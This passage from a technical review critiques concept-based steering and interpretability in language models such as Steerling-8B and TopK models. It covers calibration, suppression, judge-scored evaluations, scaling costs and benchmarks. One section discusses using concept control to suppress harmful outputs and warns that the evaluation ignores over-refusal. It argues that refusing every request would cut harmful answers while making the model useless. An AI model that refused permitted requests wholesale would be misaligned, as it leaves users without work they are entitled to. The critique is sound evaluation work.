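The peak is the most that one unit of the direction can add to any token's logit. If the target is 10 and a concept's peak is 0.5, the strength is 10 / 0.5 = 20. With a peak of 2, it would be 5. A logit shift of 10 multiplies a token's odds by about 22,000 relative to any token that the concept doesn't affect.

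The rule spares users from tuning 33,732 concepts by hand, but it controls the effect of steering only loosely. It computes the effect of one addition that goes straight to the output head, whereas the program makes several additions and the layers between them transform the result. The actual shift could therefore be much larger or smaller than $\tau$. The rule also uses only one token per concept, so a concept that raises a single word by 10 and everything else by less than 1 would count as about equally strong as one that raises two hundred words by 9. Concepts whose embeddings barely align with any word get the largest strengths. With a peak of 0.05, the strength would be 200, which would add ten times as much to the hidden state as in the first example.

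### Suppressing a concept

Suppression combines two operations. The program makes $\gamma$ negative, which pushes the hidden state away from the concept, and it also directly lowers the logits of the concept's words. The second operation uses each token's alignment with the concept, $a_c[v] = e_c \cdot W_v$. Simply subtracting a multiple $s$ of the alignment from every logit would raise the logits of tokens with negative alignment.

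Madsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a concept for academic and commercial publishing. Plain subtraction lowers the words related to publishing, as intended, but it also promotes words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" that have nothing to do with the subject and merely point the other way. Their solution is to apply ReLU to the alignment first, so that negative values become 0:

$$\ell_v \longrightarrow \ell_v - s \cdot \text{ReLU}(a_c[v])$$

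An invented example with three tokens and $s = 10$ shows the difference:

| Token | Alignment with publishing | Logit before | After plain subtraction | After gated subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| journal | 0.5 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| letter | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| breakpoints | −0.4 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Probability of "breakpoints" | | 0.5% | 50% | 2% |

Amplification also affects the opposed words, but it makes them less likely. A further drop in the probability of an already very unlikely word can go unnoticed, whereas raising the probabilities of thousands of unlikely words can cause one of them to appear in the text.

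The gate covers only the second operation. The negative push on the hidden state still reaches the output head, where it raises the scores of the opposed words just as plain subtraction does, unless the layers in between counteract it. A strong negative push could therefore bring "breakpoints" back. The gated step also lowers a word's score in every context. Suppressing the publishing concept would presumably make "paper" and "volume" less likely in a text about wallpaper or loudspeakers.

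Removing a concept's words also doesn't necessarily remove the idea, because the list has many neighbouring concepts and the unnamed units can carry the same subject. A model prevented from using the vocabulary of tenancy law could still tell a tenant to see someone qualified and write a firm letter.

### Overwriting the units instead

Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the Python package released with the weights, has a simpler control. The user gives a concept's number and a value for its unit, and the documentation suggests 2.0 to amplify and −1.0 to suppress. Overwriting the unit happens in the concept module, after the last layer, so it adds a fixed vector to the logits, as in CB-LLM, and doesn't change the hidden state at that position. Researchers outside the company have tested this kind of overwriting.

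Both suggested values lie outside the unit's range of 0 to 1, so the package's own examples fail Madsen and colleagues' validity condition. A value of 0 removes the concept's contribution, but −1.0 subtracts the concept's embedding even from text that never contained the concept. Without a gate like the one above, this subtraction promotes the opposed words.

The package's values also aren't calibrated, so a value that works well for one concept may not work for another. Raising a unit from 0 to 2.0 adds 1 to the logit of a token whose weight from that concept is 0.5, but adds 10 if the weight is 5.

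Nguyen describes another suppression method, which deletes a concept's contribution in the concept module and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. "Steering Steerling-8B" can therefore mean several operations, and a result for one doesn't carry over to the others.

### How Guide Labs scores steered text

To measure amplification, Madsen and colleagues chose 72 concepts at random and had the model continue a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. A language model then gave each continuation a concept score and a quality score, both from 0 to 2. For the concept score, it saw the concept's name and description and judged by meaning, so the text didn't have to contain the name. A 1 meant the concept was present but weak or indirect, and a 2 meant there was strong evidence of it. For the quality score, it saw the prompt and rated how fluent and coherent the continuation was. Severe repetition scored 0 and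 mild repetition 1, so this score penalizes repetition that perplexity can miss.

The judge was Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct, the same model that had tagged the text and named the concepts. It may therefore apply a definition of a concept that a person would disagree with. That probably doesn't favour steering over prompting, since a prompt containing the concept's name and description gives the model writing the text the criteria the judge will apply.

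The harmonic mean, $2 / (1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{quality})$, combines the two scores and is low if either score is low. The table also includes Nguyen's separate test from February 2026, which used 100 concepts with 20 prompts each.

| | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen's test, unsteered | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| Nguyen's test, steered | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
| After main training, unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
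| After main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main training, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering clearly brings in a concept that would otherwise be absent. It lowers text quality by 16% in Nguyen's test and by 12% after the main training run, compared with unsteered text from the same test. But prompting produced far better text, scoring 1.588, and had a better harmonic mean than steering. Unsteered text scored only 1.108 in that comparison, perhaps because the fixed prompt gave the model no particular subject to write about, while a described concept did.

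Mid-training brought the steering score to 1.148, almost level with the earlier prompting score of 1.156. This doesn't show that the finished model responds equally well to both methods, because the mid-trained model may also follow prompts better, and the comparison of the two training stages includes only steered text.

Nguyen concludes that concept adherence and quality "remain high simultaneously", which is generous for the concept score. If the February judge used the same scale, the average of 0.783 is below the score for "weak or indirect". That average could come from most texts expressing the concept weakly, or from about 39% expressing it fully and the rest not at all, and a user would experience these cases very differently.

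A harmonic mean of two averages has a related weakness. If half the texts score 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and the other half the reverse, both averages are 1, and so is their harmonic mean, although no text is any good. Madsen and colleagues also computed the harmonic mean for each text and then averaged, which would give 0 in that case. On this stricter measure, the mid-trained model scored 0.963 instead of 1.148, evidently because some texts did well on one score at the expense of the other. Before mid-training, the model scored 0.843 on the stricter measure.

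These scores also don't show how the amount of the concept and the quality of the text change with steering strength. Nguyen's steered texts have less of the concept and better prose than the technical report's, as one would expect from weaker steering. But the unsteered texts also differ in quality, 1.633 against 1.108, so the prompts or the model must have contributed. Running the same concepts and prompts at several values of $\tau$ would show where the prose starts to break down.

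### Training the model to respond

The scores after the main run disappointed Madsen and colleagues, who had expected a model built around concepts to respond to them. For about a third of the concepts, the named unit stayed near 0 throughout the text, however strongly they injected its embedding. They explain that training had not included injected vectors, so the model had no way to respond to them.

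The injection can still affect the output when the named unit is inactive, because the output head receives whatever the injection left in the final hidden state. If the named unit stayed near 0, the explanation would attribute the steered words to the unnamed units or the residual, even though a person had asked for the named concept.

Their remedy was to practise steering during mid-training. They prepared about 400 million tokens in which each token carries only the concepts it expresses. In four short phases, the program injected a concept at the masked positions that had its label, and training added two losses to the usual token loss:

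$$L_{\text{respond}} = -\,\text{average of } \log k_{c,t}, \qquad L_{\text{express}} = -\,\text{average of } \log \sum_{y \in T_c} p_t(y)$$

The respond loss falls as the injected concept's unit, $k_{c,t}$, approaches 1; it is 1.61 when the unit is at 0.2 and 0.11 when the unit is at 0.9. The express loss falls as the model puts more probability on $T_c$, the words with the highest lift for the concept. The express loss is needed because a unit can be fully active while its embedding mostly promotes filler words.

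To isolate the effect of the steering phases, Madsen and colleagues ran the same 10-billion-token version of mid-training with and without them. With the steering phases, the concept score was 1.244 instead of 1.208, and quality was 1.139 instead of 0.989. The concept score had been 1.072 after the main run, so most of its improvement came from ordinary further training. The steering phases mainly taught the model to write better prose while being steered.

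The full mid-training run, with 150 billion tokens, ended with a quality score of 1.064, below the short run's 1.139. The two runs used different mixtures of text, which may explain the gap. Alternatively, the model's steering ability may have weakened, since the steering phases came at the start and nearly all the remaining training did not include them.

The express loss rewards words characteristic of a concept, and text full of those words is likely to get a good concept score. The quality score penalizes incoherent text, but a coherent paragraph that uses the vocabulary of tidal physics without explaining anything about tides might still do well on both scores.

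### Several concepts, and conversations

To steer towards several concepts at once, the program adds their embeddings, divides the sum by its length and injects the result. Nguyen calls this "concept algebra" and argues that real conversations need it. A health assistant, for instance, might have to give medical guidance while considering the legal consequences.

The evidence that combinations work consists of selected examples, and there are some reasons for caution in how the program combines concepts. It adds the embeddings before scaling them, so a longer embedding dominates. If one is (3, 0) and the other is (0, 1), the combined direction is about (0.95, 0.32), and the first concept gets three times the push of the second. Even if two embeddings have equal length, the combined direction has a component of only about 0.71 along each when they are at right angles. The calibration then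 depends on the single token with the largest combined effect, which may belong entirely to one concept.

The combined vector is also the same at every masked position. A good answer about medicine and law would have some sentences about each, but the vector favours words related to both throughout. Diffusion may help, because the model can place medical words in one part of a block and legal words in another, but measuring how often it does would require a test that scores each concept separately.

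Nguyen's examples of steering single concepts are also selected. Given an open-ended prompt, the beginning of a list of things to know before starting, the unsteered model wrote a software installation guide. Nguyen then steered the model towards five other subjects from the same prompt. For suppression, he used a tenant's complaint about a landlord who kept a deposit, and tried to stop the model mentioning tenancy law. The unsteered model had suggested an attorney and mediation. Ismail and colleagues had earlier published a few examples of removing an unwanted concept. Such examples show that an effect can occur, but not how often.

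In June 2026, Guide Labs opened an invitation-only preview of Clarity, a chat product based on the instruction-tuned version of Steerling-8B. Users search for a concept, amplify or suppress it, and compare the result with the original answer. In one demonstration, the model answers a question about African fauna with land animals, and amplifying "Marine Sea Life" adds fish. The company acknowledges that a different prompt can often achieve the same result as amplification. It argues more strongly for suppression, which can work even when the prompt encourages the concept.

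Guide Labs demonstrates suppression on a description of a computer scientist that used male words. Suppressing "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral, and Guide Labs concludes that people can be more confident in using the chatbot to support hiring. That doesn't follow, because the demonstration changed the wording of one description and didn't test any hiring decisions. The concept's name also doesn't mention gender, so someone looking for a gender control would have to discover by trial, or from the explanation of an output, that this was the concept to suppress.

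The scores in the table may not apply to Clarity, because they come from the model before instruction tuning, and Madsen and colleagues left the two steering losses out of that tuning. Suppressing a concept can also be harder in a conversation than with a single prompt, since earlier messages may already be full of that concept.

### Auditing an output and correcting it

Steering is most useful if a user knows which concept to change. For this, Madsen and colleagues add up each concept's contributions over a chunk of generated text:

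$$\Gamma_i = \sum_{t \in \text{chunk}} k_{i,t} \,(K_i \cdot W_{y_t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token that the model wrote at position $t$. Ranking the concepts by $\Gamma_i$ shows which ones added most to the logits of the words in the text, but not which ones led the model to choose those words over the alternatives. For example, a medicine concept that adds 4 to the logits of both "doctor" and "nurse" may rank first for a sentence about a doctor, but suppressing it wouldn't change the relative probability of the two words. Ranking concepts by how much more they added to the logit of the chosen word than to that of its closest rival would be a better guide to what to suppress.

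Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies this steering to harmful outputs. First, the user looks up the concepts behind an output and retrieves similar passages from the training data. These passages can be only loosely related to the output. For a sentence about proving that the square root of 2 is irrational, the results shown include a passage on counterexamples and a teaser for a post about changing culture through language. Then the user either suppresses the concepts responsible or replaces the concept values that the harmful prompt produced with those of a refusal, such as "I cannot help with that".

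Guide Labs tested concept control on prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation from WildGuard, a public dataset. The share of prompts that led to a harmful response fell from 80% with no intervention to 29% with concept control. The company says this beats a Llama model of similar size that it fine-tuned on 10,000 corrective examples. Its earlier release announcement had presented concept control as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples.

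The drop from 80% to 29% is substantial, and the intervention needed no new training. But the comparison with fine-tuning changes both the method and the model. Fine-tuning Steerling-8B on the same examples would separate their effects. The saving in labelled examples also excludes the labels for the entire training corpus, which made concept control possible.

A larger problem is that the reported figure covers only harmful prompts. Refusing every prompt would lower the rate of harmful responses but make the model useless, so the test should also count the harmless requests that the model refuses. If someone already knows which prompts are harmful, a program can print a refusal without running the model, and the rate of harmful responses would be 0%. Concept control would improve on this if the model's own units could reliably identify harmful requests, or if suppression could remove the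 dangerous part of an answer and leave the rest usable.

The remaining 29% of prompts still got a harmful answer, even with the concept values of a refusal in place or the concepts responsible for it suppressed. The content of the prompt probably still reached the output through the side channel. Guide Labs calls the result an initial evaluation and says it has only begun to test how reliable the method is.

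### Whether other models can do this

Madsen and colleagues define steering as controlling a model's output without prompts. They claim that this "is not possible in other existing models", but their own survey of earlier work describes methods that do it. Some compute a direction from examples with and without the wanted behaviour, and others pick a direction from a dictionary of features found in a model's activations. Both add the direction to an ordinary model's hidden states to strengthen the behaviour, or subtract it to weaken the behaviour. Steerling-8B's amplification formula performs the same operation.

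A vector added upstream affects the logits as it would in a model without the concept module. The module contributes the vector and a name for it.

Steerling-8B's steering vectors are still distinctive because they are trained parameters of the model. With the other methods, developers estimate a direction after training, and the result depends on the examples and procedure they use. Steerling-8B comes with a direction for each of its 33,732 concepts, so developers don't have to collect examples for them. The effect of each direction at the output head is known exactly because training used the same vector there.

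That advantage is clearest at the last step, but Madsen and colleagues inject the vector earlier. The main training run did not train layer 25 to use concept embeddings, because the concept module uses them only after the last layer. The claim that steering injects a direction "the model already relies on" is therefore true at the bottleneck but doubtful in earlier layers. A third of the concepts had units that never responded, and steering required special phases, both of which fit this explanation.

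The embeddings aren't arbitrary in the earlier layers, though. Steerling-8B uses the same table of vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so an embedding that promotes "tenant" also resembles the input vector for that word. That may be why injection worked at all before the model was trained with it. Injecting trained and estimated directions into Steerling-8B for the same concepts and at matched strength could settle whether trained ones steer better. Madsen and colleagues compare their steering only with prompting and with no steering.

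## Steerling-8B: what the concept layer costs in fluency and capability

Steering makes Steerling-8B's text worse, and the concept layer may make the model less fluent and capable even when nobody steers it. The layer uses parameters and computation that could have gone into a larger model, and its extra losses compete with token prediction during training. Measuring this effect requires two models that differ only in whether they have the layer. Madsen and colleagues trained such pairs at small scale and extrapolated to 8 billion parameters.

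### Pairs of small models

The comparison covers two kinds of model, an ordinary left-to-right one and the causal diffusion design of Steerling-8B, each trained with and without the concept layer. The two models in each pair have the same backbone, training text and optimiser settings. The backbones range from 10 million to 5 billion parameters.

For each of the four families, the team set four amounts of computation, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). For each amount, they trained models of four to six sizes, giving smaller models more text so that every run used about the same computation. They then fitted a curve to the results to find the lowest loss achievable with that amount. This method counts the concept layer's computation, which a comparison of two equally large models would not do.

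The loss is the usual token loss on held-out text, whereas CB-LLM's perplexity was measured on text the models had generated themselves. For diffusion models, the loss is averaged over different proportions of masked tokens, so it is on a different scale. Therefore, only comparisons within a pair are meaningful.

In every family the best loss $L$ falls slowly as compute $C$ grows, and the team fitted a power law, $L = a\,C^{\alpha}$:

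| | $\alpha$ without concepts | $\alpha$ with concepts | Fall in loss from ten times the compute, without | The same, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 | 13% | 15% |
| Causal diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11% | 15% |

Madsen and colleagues show the fitted difference in loss between the members of a pair only as the distance between two lines on a chart, and they call it small without giving a number. The exponents show that the models with concepts improve faster in both pairs, although the company's web summary, also by Madsen and colleagues, says that the lines have "the same slope and a small constant gap". If the faster improvement continued, the gap would close and the concept layer would eventually make models better at predicting text.

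That is hard to believe, and the team has a more plausible explanation. Every model in the experiment has the same library of 33,732 concepts, which is too large for the smallest models. This raises their losses and makes the fitted line steeper than it would be among larger models. The explanation is reasonable, but it also means the fits can't show how large the gap is without this distortion.

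The experiment is also limited by the range of compute it covers. The team describes this range as three orders of magnitude, but the listed budgets span a factor of 17 for the models without concepts and 31 for those with them. Steerling-8B used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, about 250 times the largest budget. A curve fitted to the small concept models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, so its perplexity was 12% higher than forecast. That is fairly accurate for such a long extrapolation, and a plain power law would have predicted 2.25. But this only tests whether small concept models predict a large one, not how well an 8-billion-parameter model without concepts would have done.

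### What a fixed offset means

Suppose a concept layer always raises the loss by 2%. Loss falls slowly with compute, with an exponent of −0.06, so a developer would need about 39% more compute to offset the increase at any scale. Now suppose the penalty doubled with every tenfold increase in compute, from 2% to 4% to 8%. Offsetting it would take 39% more compute at first, then 92% more, then 3.6 times as much. A penalty that grew this way would rule out the design for the largest models, while a constant 2% might be acceptable.

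The 2% is invented, but the example shows that even a small gap in loss can take a lot of compute to close. The technical report says that concepts shift the *exponents* by a small, fixed offset. The effect of such an offset on the loss compounds as compute grows. Here the shift favours the concept models, so the data give no sign of a growing penalty, but they don't establish a constant one either.

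Ismail and colleagues had reported similar results in December 2025 for pairs of models at three sizes in each family, tested on five multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that the paired models' learning curves almost overlapped and the fitted lines were close to parallel, and concluded that interpretability "behaves like a fixed tax".

Their post describes a layer without a residual, though, and a later experiment suggests that leaving it out may substantially reduce capability. Madsen and colleagues trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters with and without the residual. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage from four options, it scored about 36% with the residual and 31% without. Guessing scores 25%, so leaving out the residual cut the model's margin above guessing by nearly half. Part of the cause may be that the unnamed embeddings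 were compressed into combinations of 256 shared vectors, which limits the unnamed part to at most 256 of the hidden state's 2,304 dimensions. If the December models stored full embeddings, they would not have had this limit.

The residual helps explain why the concept layer reduces fluency and capability so little in the later design. In ordinary use, the output head still receives the original hidden state, so the layer takes no information away from it. The remaining reduction comes from the layer's size and from how its loss terms and the dropout affect training.

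### A shrinking share of the parameters

Of the concept layer's drawbacks, its size is the easiest to predict. The layer stores two vectors for each named concept, each as long as the hidden state is wide. Doubling the width therefore doubles the size of the concept layer but roughly quadruples the size of each backbone layer. In the smallest model in the experiment, the concept layer adds 74 million parameters to the other 9 million, making up 89% of the total. In the 5-billion-parameter model, it adds about 313 million, or 5%. Its share is 4% in Steerling-8B, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to fall below 1% in the largest models that companies train.

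This holds only while the list of concepts stays the same. The team hopes to reach a vocabulary of millions of concepts. Storing a million named concepts the current way, at Steerling-8B's width, would take about 8 billion parameters, as many as the rest of the model.

### Steerling-8B against other open models

The full-size model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens in its main run, which took 320 graphics processors about 21 days, and on another 150 billion in mid-training. Madsen and colleagues compared it with six open models of similar size, and their web summary also lists the compute each one used relative to Steerling-8B. HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA test everyday reasoning. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, ARC-Challenge school science, GSM8K arithmetic word problems, and MATH competition mathematics. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

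| | Compute | Average | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | MATH | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 46.4 | 52.3 | 44.4 | 8.0 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2× | 48.2 | 45.9 | 46.3 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 17.4 | 6.0 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 79.2 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 | 65.9 | 45.9 | 70.3 | 31.4 | 70.5 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
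| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 | 63.7 | 79.8 | 67.5 | 19.1 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 80.1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 60.4 | 64.3 | 53.2 | 46.4 | 24.3 | 81.2 | 72.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16× | 60.0 | 65.4 | 53.1 | 48.7 | 16.0 | 79.1 | 77.3 | 80.6 |

Steerling-8B scores 6.2 points below the six peers' average of 57.8. The gap is 11%, which the team rounds to about 10%. This is a respectable result for a model that used between half and a sixteenth of the peers' compute.

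The team also says that Steerling-8B is ahead of models trained at comparable budgets. It does beat Llama 2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA used about the same compute as those two and scores ten points higher than Steerling-8B. LLaDA is also the closest match in design, as the only other diffusion model in the table. Steerling-8B leads Llama 2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K. Without that benchmark, it averages 52.9, compared with 54.0 for Llama 2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. Steerling-8B scored only 14.0 on GSM8K before mid-training, when the team trained it on a large additional amount of mathematical text.

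These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in architecture, training text and compute. The peers' scores mostly come from their own developers' reports, which may have used different test procedures. Some of Steerling-8B's weakness has known causes unrelated to concepts. Its MMLU score peaked halfway through the main run and then fell by about a quarter as the share of masked tokens rose. When the team trained the finished model on 10 billion more tokens with a uniform mix of masking levels, MMLU rose from 29.8 to 41.6. With heavy masking it fell to 28.0. The concept layer's effect could therefore be smaller than the 11% gap, but it could equally be larger, because the extra mathematics in mid-training may have offset part of it. Training the same diffusion model on the same 1.35 trillion tokens without the layer would separate these effects,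 but the main run alone took about 161,000 processor-hours.

The gap is also wider for the instruction-tuned chat version of Steerling-8B. It averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, 26% below the 45.4 average of five tuned peers (the same models without Gemma). It beat Llama 2, which scored 27.9, but trailed LLaDA, which scored 54.7. The team considers the result competitive for the compute used, but that is harder to accept here than for the base model.

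### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues claim that the concept layer reduces fluency and capability only slightly, and that models of this design become more interpretable as they grow. They measure interpretability in four ways.

*Concept loss* and *independence loss* are those training losses computed on held-out text. *Alignment* is the language model's rating of how well the tokens a concept boosts match the concept's name.

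*Concept contribution* is the share of a logit that comes through the units instead of the residual. With $n$, $u$ and $r$ for the amounts that the named units, the unnamed units and the residual add to the logit of a token,

$$\text{contribution} = \frac{|n| + |u|}{|n| + |u| + |r|}$$

The formula counts named and unnamed units equally. If the named units add 0.5 to a logit, the unnamed ones 3 and the residual 0.5, the contribution is 87.5%. It is also 87.5% if the named units add 3 and the unnamed ones 0.5, although a reader would learn far more from the second explanation. Steerling-8B scored 87.6% after mid-training, but the results tables give no separate share for the named units, so the share of its predictions that passes through named concepts is unknown. One could estimate it by deleting the unnamed part and the residual and testing what the model can still do.

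The absolute values cause another problem. If the named units add 10, the unnamed units subtract 10 and the residual adds 1, the combined contribution of the named and unnamed units is 95%, but the logit is 1, all of it from the residual. Leaving out the residual gives a perfect score by construction, but the model trained without it was clearly worse at its task.

A more direct check does support the claim that the model relies little on the residual. When Guide Labs removed the residual from the finished model, scores on several benchmarks changed only slightly. Training had often dropped the residual at random, so the model had learned to work without it.

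The independence loss measures only linear relationships, and it depends on the scale of the values because it squares covariances rather than correlations. Halving every value in both parts would cut the loss to a sixteenth without making the parts any less related. When a larger model has a lower loss, its two parts may be more independent, or their values may simply be smaller.

### How the measures change with scale

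Across the small models, all four measures improved with compute for both the left-to-right and the diffusion design, though the trends are noisy. Compute alone explains 49% to 75% of the variation among models, while a fit that treats model size and amount of training text separately explains 62% to 94%. Larger models had lower concept and independence losses, while alignment improved mainly with more training text. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore can't get the best value of every measure at once.

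The table compares forecasts from the small models with what Steerling-8B achieved. The forecasts are for the model after mid-training.

| | Better | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and text | After main training | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
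| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Contribution and alignment were close to both forecasts. The concept loss was too, but this is a weak test because a model that ignored the text would score almost as well. Ismail and colleagues had measured detection by AUC, which corrects for this, and found it flat across model sizes. They also found that how much a concept concentrates on a few tokens stayed flat, and that only independence improved.

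Madsen and colleagues emphasise that Steerling-8B's independence loss was lower than the 2.16 forecast from compute alone. But it was two and a half times the 0.62 forecast by the other fit, which matches the small models more closely. After instruction tuning the loss rose to 2.86, worse than both forecasts, and the team doesn't know why. The tuned model's named and unnamed parts overlap more, so its explanations may divide credit between them less cleanly.

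Steerling-8B's main run also suggests that interpretability doesn't simply rise with training. Besides the late jump in the independence loss, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell, while the concept loss fell early and then rose slowly. Only contribution was still improving when the run finished. Much of this was probably caused by the run's changing schedules for masking and true labels, whereas the small models used a steadier recipe. If so, the small models' trends can be used to forecast a large model only if its developers also keep the recipe the same.

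## Models whose units are named after training

Guide Labs listed and labelled Steerling-8B's named concepts before training the model. A developer can instead let a model learn its own units while it learns to predict text, then study each unit and name it. This avoids the labelling, and the units can reflect distinctions that nobody thought to list. But each name depends on someone's interpretation of the evidence, with no labels to check it against.

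### Sparse autoencoders

Much of this work builds on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the hidden states of a finished language model. A hidden state is hard to read because nearly all its numbers are active at once and most of them take part in many unrelated concepts. The autoencoder rewrites it as a much longer list in which almost every value is 0. An encoder $E$ produces the long list, a function called TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to 0, and a decoder $D$ tries to rebuild the hidden state from what remains:

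$$c = \text{TopK}(E(h)), \qquad \hat{h} = D(c)$$

With $K = 2$, TopK turns (0.2, 3.1, 0, 1.4, 0.6) into (0, 3.1, 0, 1.4, 0). Training minimises the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. Because the decoder is linear, the rebuilt state $\hat{h}$ is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each active unit, scaled by the unit's value. Steerling-8B's named part has the same form, but its labels determine what each vector should stand for. An autoencoder's units start without names, and researchers name them after the words or passages that activate them most.

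*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) lists several drawbacks of autoencoders. An autoencoder never rebuilds the hidden state exactly. If none of its units responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the autoencoder may have missed the concept, or the language model may never have learned it as a distinct pattern. Autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points also learn different units. To avoid these problems, the team makes the language model itself sparse, so that it needs no autoencoder.

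### TopK language models

In a TopK language model, each layer except the last two ends by keeping the 64 largest numbers in the hidden state and setting the others to 0. The hidden state has 1,024 or 2,048 numbers, so at most about 6% or 3% of them are active at any position. Each number is a unit that someone can try to name.

Training a model this sparse from the start works badly, so Takahashi and colleagues phase the restriction in. For a layer's values $x$, with $f$ a simple function such as ReLU, the output during training is

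$$y = \alpha f(x) + (1 - \alpha)\,\text{TopK}(f(x))$$

The factor $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0 over the first fifth of training, so values outside the top 64 pass at full strength at first, at half strength midway through this period, and not at all after it.

The last two layers stay dense to preserve the model's ability to predict, so the sparse units don't feed the output head directly. In a 24-layer model, for example, a unit in layer 22 affects the next word only through the two dense layers after it. A logit therefore can't be split exactly among the sparse units, as it can in CB-LLM or Steerling-8B.

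To find units worth naming, the team computes a score called semantic entropy. For each unit, they list the tokens on which its average value is unusually high. They compare the embedding vectors of every pair of these tokens by cosine similarity, giving more weight to pairs of common tokens, and sort the pairs into 1,000 narrow bins of similarity. With $p_i$ for the share of the weight that falls in bin $i$, the score is

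$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The score is 0 if all the weight is in one bin, 3 if it is spread evenly over eight bins, and 4.3 if it is spread evenly over twenty. Units in the ordinary 24-layer models averaged 4.3 to 4.4, and units in the sparse layers of the TopK models averaged 3.0 to 3.7.

A low score is meant to show that a unit responds to words with related meanings, but the score doesn't depend on which bins the weight falls in. If every pair of a unit's tokens is equally unrelated, with a similarity of 0.05, all the weight is in one bin and the score is 0, the same as for a set of perfect synonyms. A unit that responds to only three tokens also tends to score low, because it has few pairs to spread over the bins, so the measure is better at finding units that respond to few words than units that respond to one idea.

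The team uses it only to make a shortlist. A person then reads the tokens with the highest average values and writes a label such as "work", "numbers" or "history". The team leaves automatic labelling to later work and does not measure how well these labels fit.

To steer the model, they add a constant between 5 and 30 to one unit at every position, before the layer picks its 64 largest values. A large constant guarantees the unit a place among the 64 and pushes out the weakest of the others. They published one continuation of "Once upon a time," for each of four units. The "history" unit produced readable prose about Romans and Greeks. The "number" unit produced only number words joined by colons and "from". The "work" unit produced a repetitive passage about a power plant and a huge engine, so the unit may have more to do with machinery than with jobs. The tokens that activate a unit don't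 always show what it will make the model write.

Four chosen examples without scores are not enough to tell how often this steering works or to compare it with CB-LLM's. The examples do show that steering a single unit can change the subject of a text and can also ruin the text.

TopK models have a clearer advantage over autoencoders for following a concept through training. The "work" unit is number 894 in the hidden state in every layer and at every stage of training. During the first thousand steps, it responded selectively to the word "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all layers. With autoencoders, researchers would have to train a new one for each stage and then work out which units correspond.

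The TopK models are much less fluent and capable than ordinary models. This table compares the widest TopK model with two ordinary models, all with 24 layers. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, ARC-Easy tests easy school science, and OpenBookQA tests elementary science.

| | Ordinary, width 1,024 | Ordinary, width 2,048 | TopK, width 2,048 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
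| Perplexity on held-out training text | 11.76 | 9.33 | 11.63 | |
| Perplexity on WikiText | 15.99 | 11.73 | 21.98 | |
| LAMBADA (%) | 31.6 | 38.8 | 35.1 | near 0 |
| ARC-Easy (%) | 56.3 | 64.1 | 32.6 | about 25 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 32.1 | 37.5 | 27.9 | 25 |
| OpenBookQA (%) | 21.8 | 25.4 | 27.8 | 25 |
| WinoGrande (%) | 48.9 | 53.2 | 52.3 | 50 |

The TopK model's perplexity on text like its training data is 25% higher than that of the ordinary model of the same width and depth. It does about as well as an ordinary model half as wide. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, where the ordinary model clearly beats guessing, the TopK model loses more than three quarters of that lead, and it scores 31 points lower on ARC-Easy. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that sparsity "does not materially degrade" performance and that the accuracies differ by only a few points. The accuracies are that close on OpenBookQA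 and WinoGrande because both models are close to guessing there.

The six TopK models scored between 30% and 36% on ARC-Easy, regardless of size. An ordinary model with only eight layers scored 50%, although its perplexity on held-out training text was worse than that of the largest TopK models. Much of the loss in ability evidently doesn't show up in perplexity on familiar text, and the WikiText figures suggest that sparse models perform poorly on text unlike their training data.

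The gap also widens with depth. The TopK models' perplexity on held-out training text is 10% higher than the ordinary models' at 8 layers, about 20% higher at 16 and 25% to 27% higher at 24. Deeper models have a larger number of sparse layers, so the penalty may accumulate across layers. Steerling-8B's concept layer acts only once, after the last layer, which may be one reason its developers saw no growing penalty.

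### Continuous concept mixing

*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoCoMix, a method that adds concept units to a language model and makes it more fluent. CoCoMix trains a new model to predict the units of a sparse autoencoder that was trained on an older model. The older model is GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and its autoencoder has 32,768 units. The new models have 69 million, 386 million and 1.38 billion parameters.

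At each position in the training text, four things happen:

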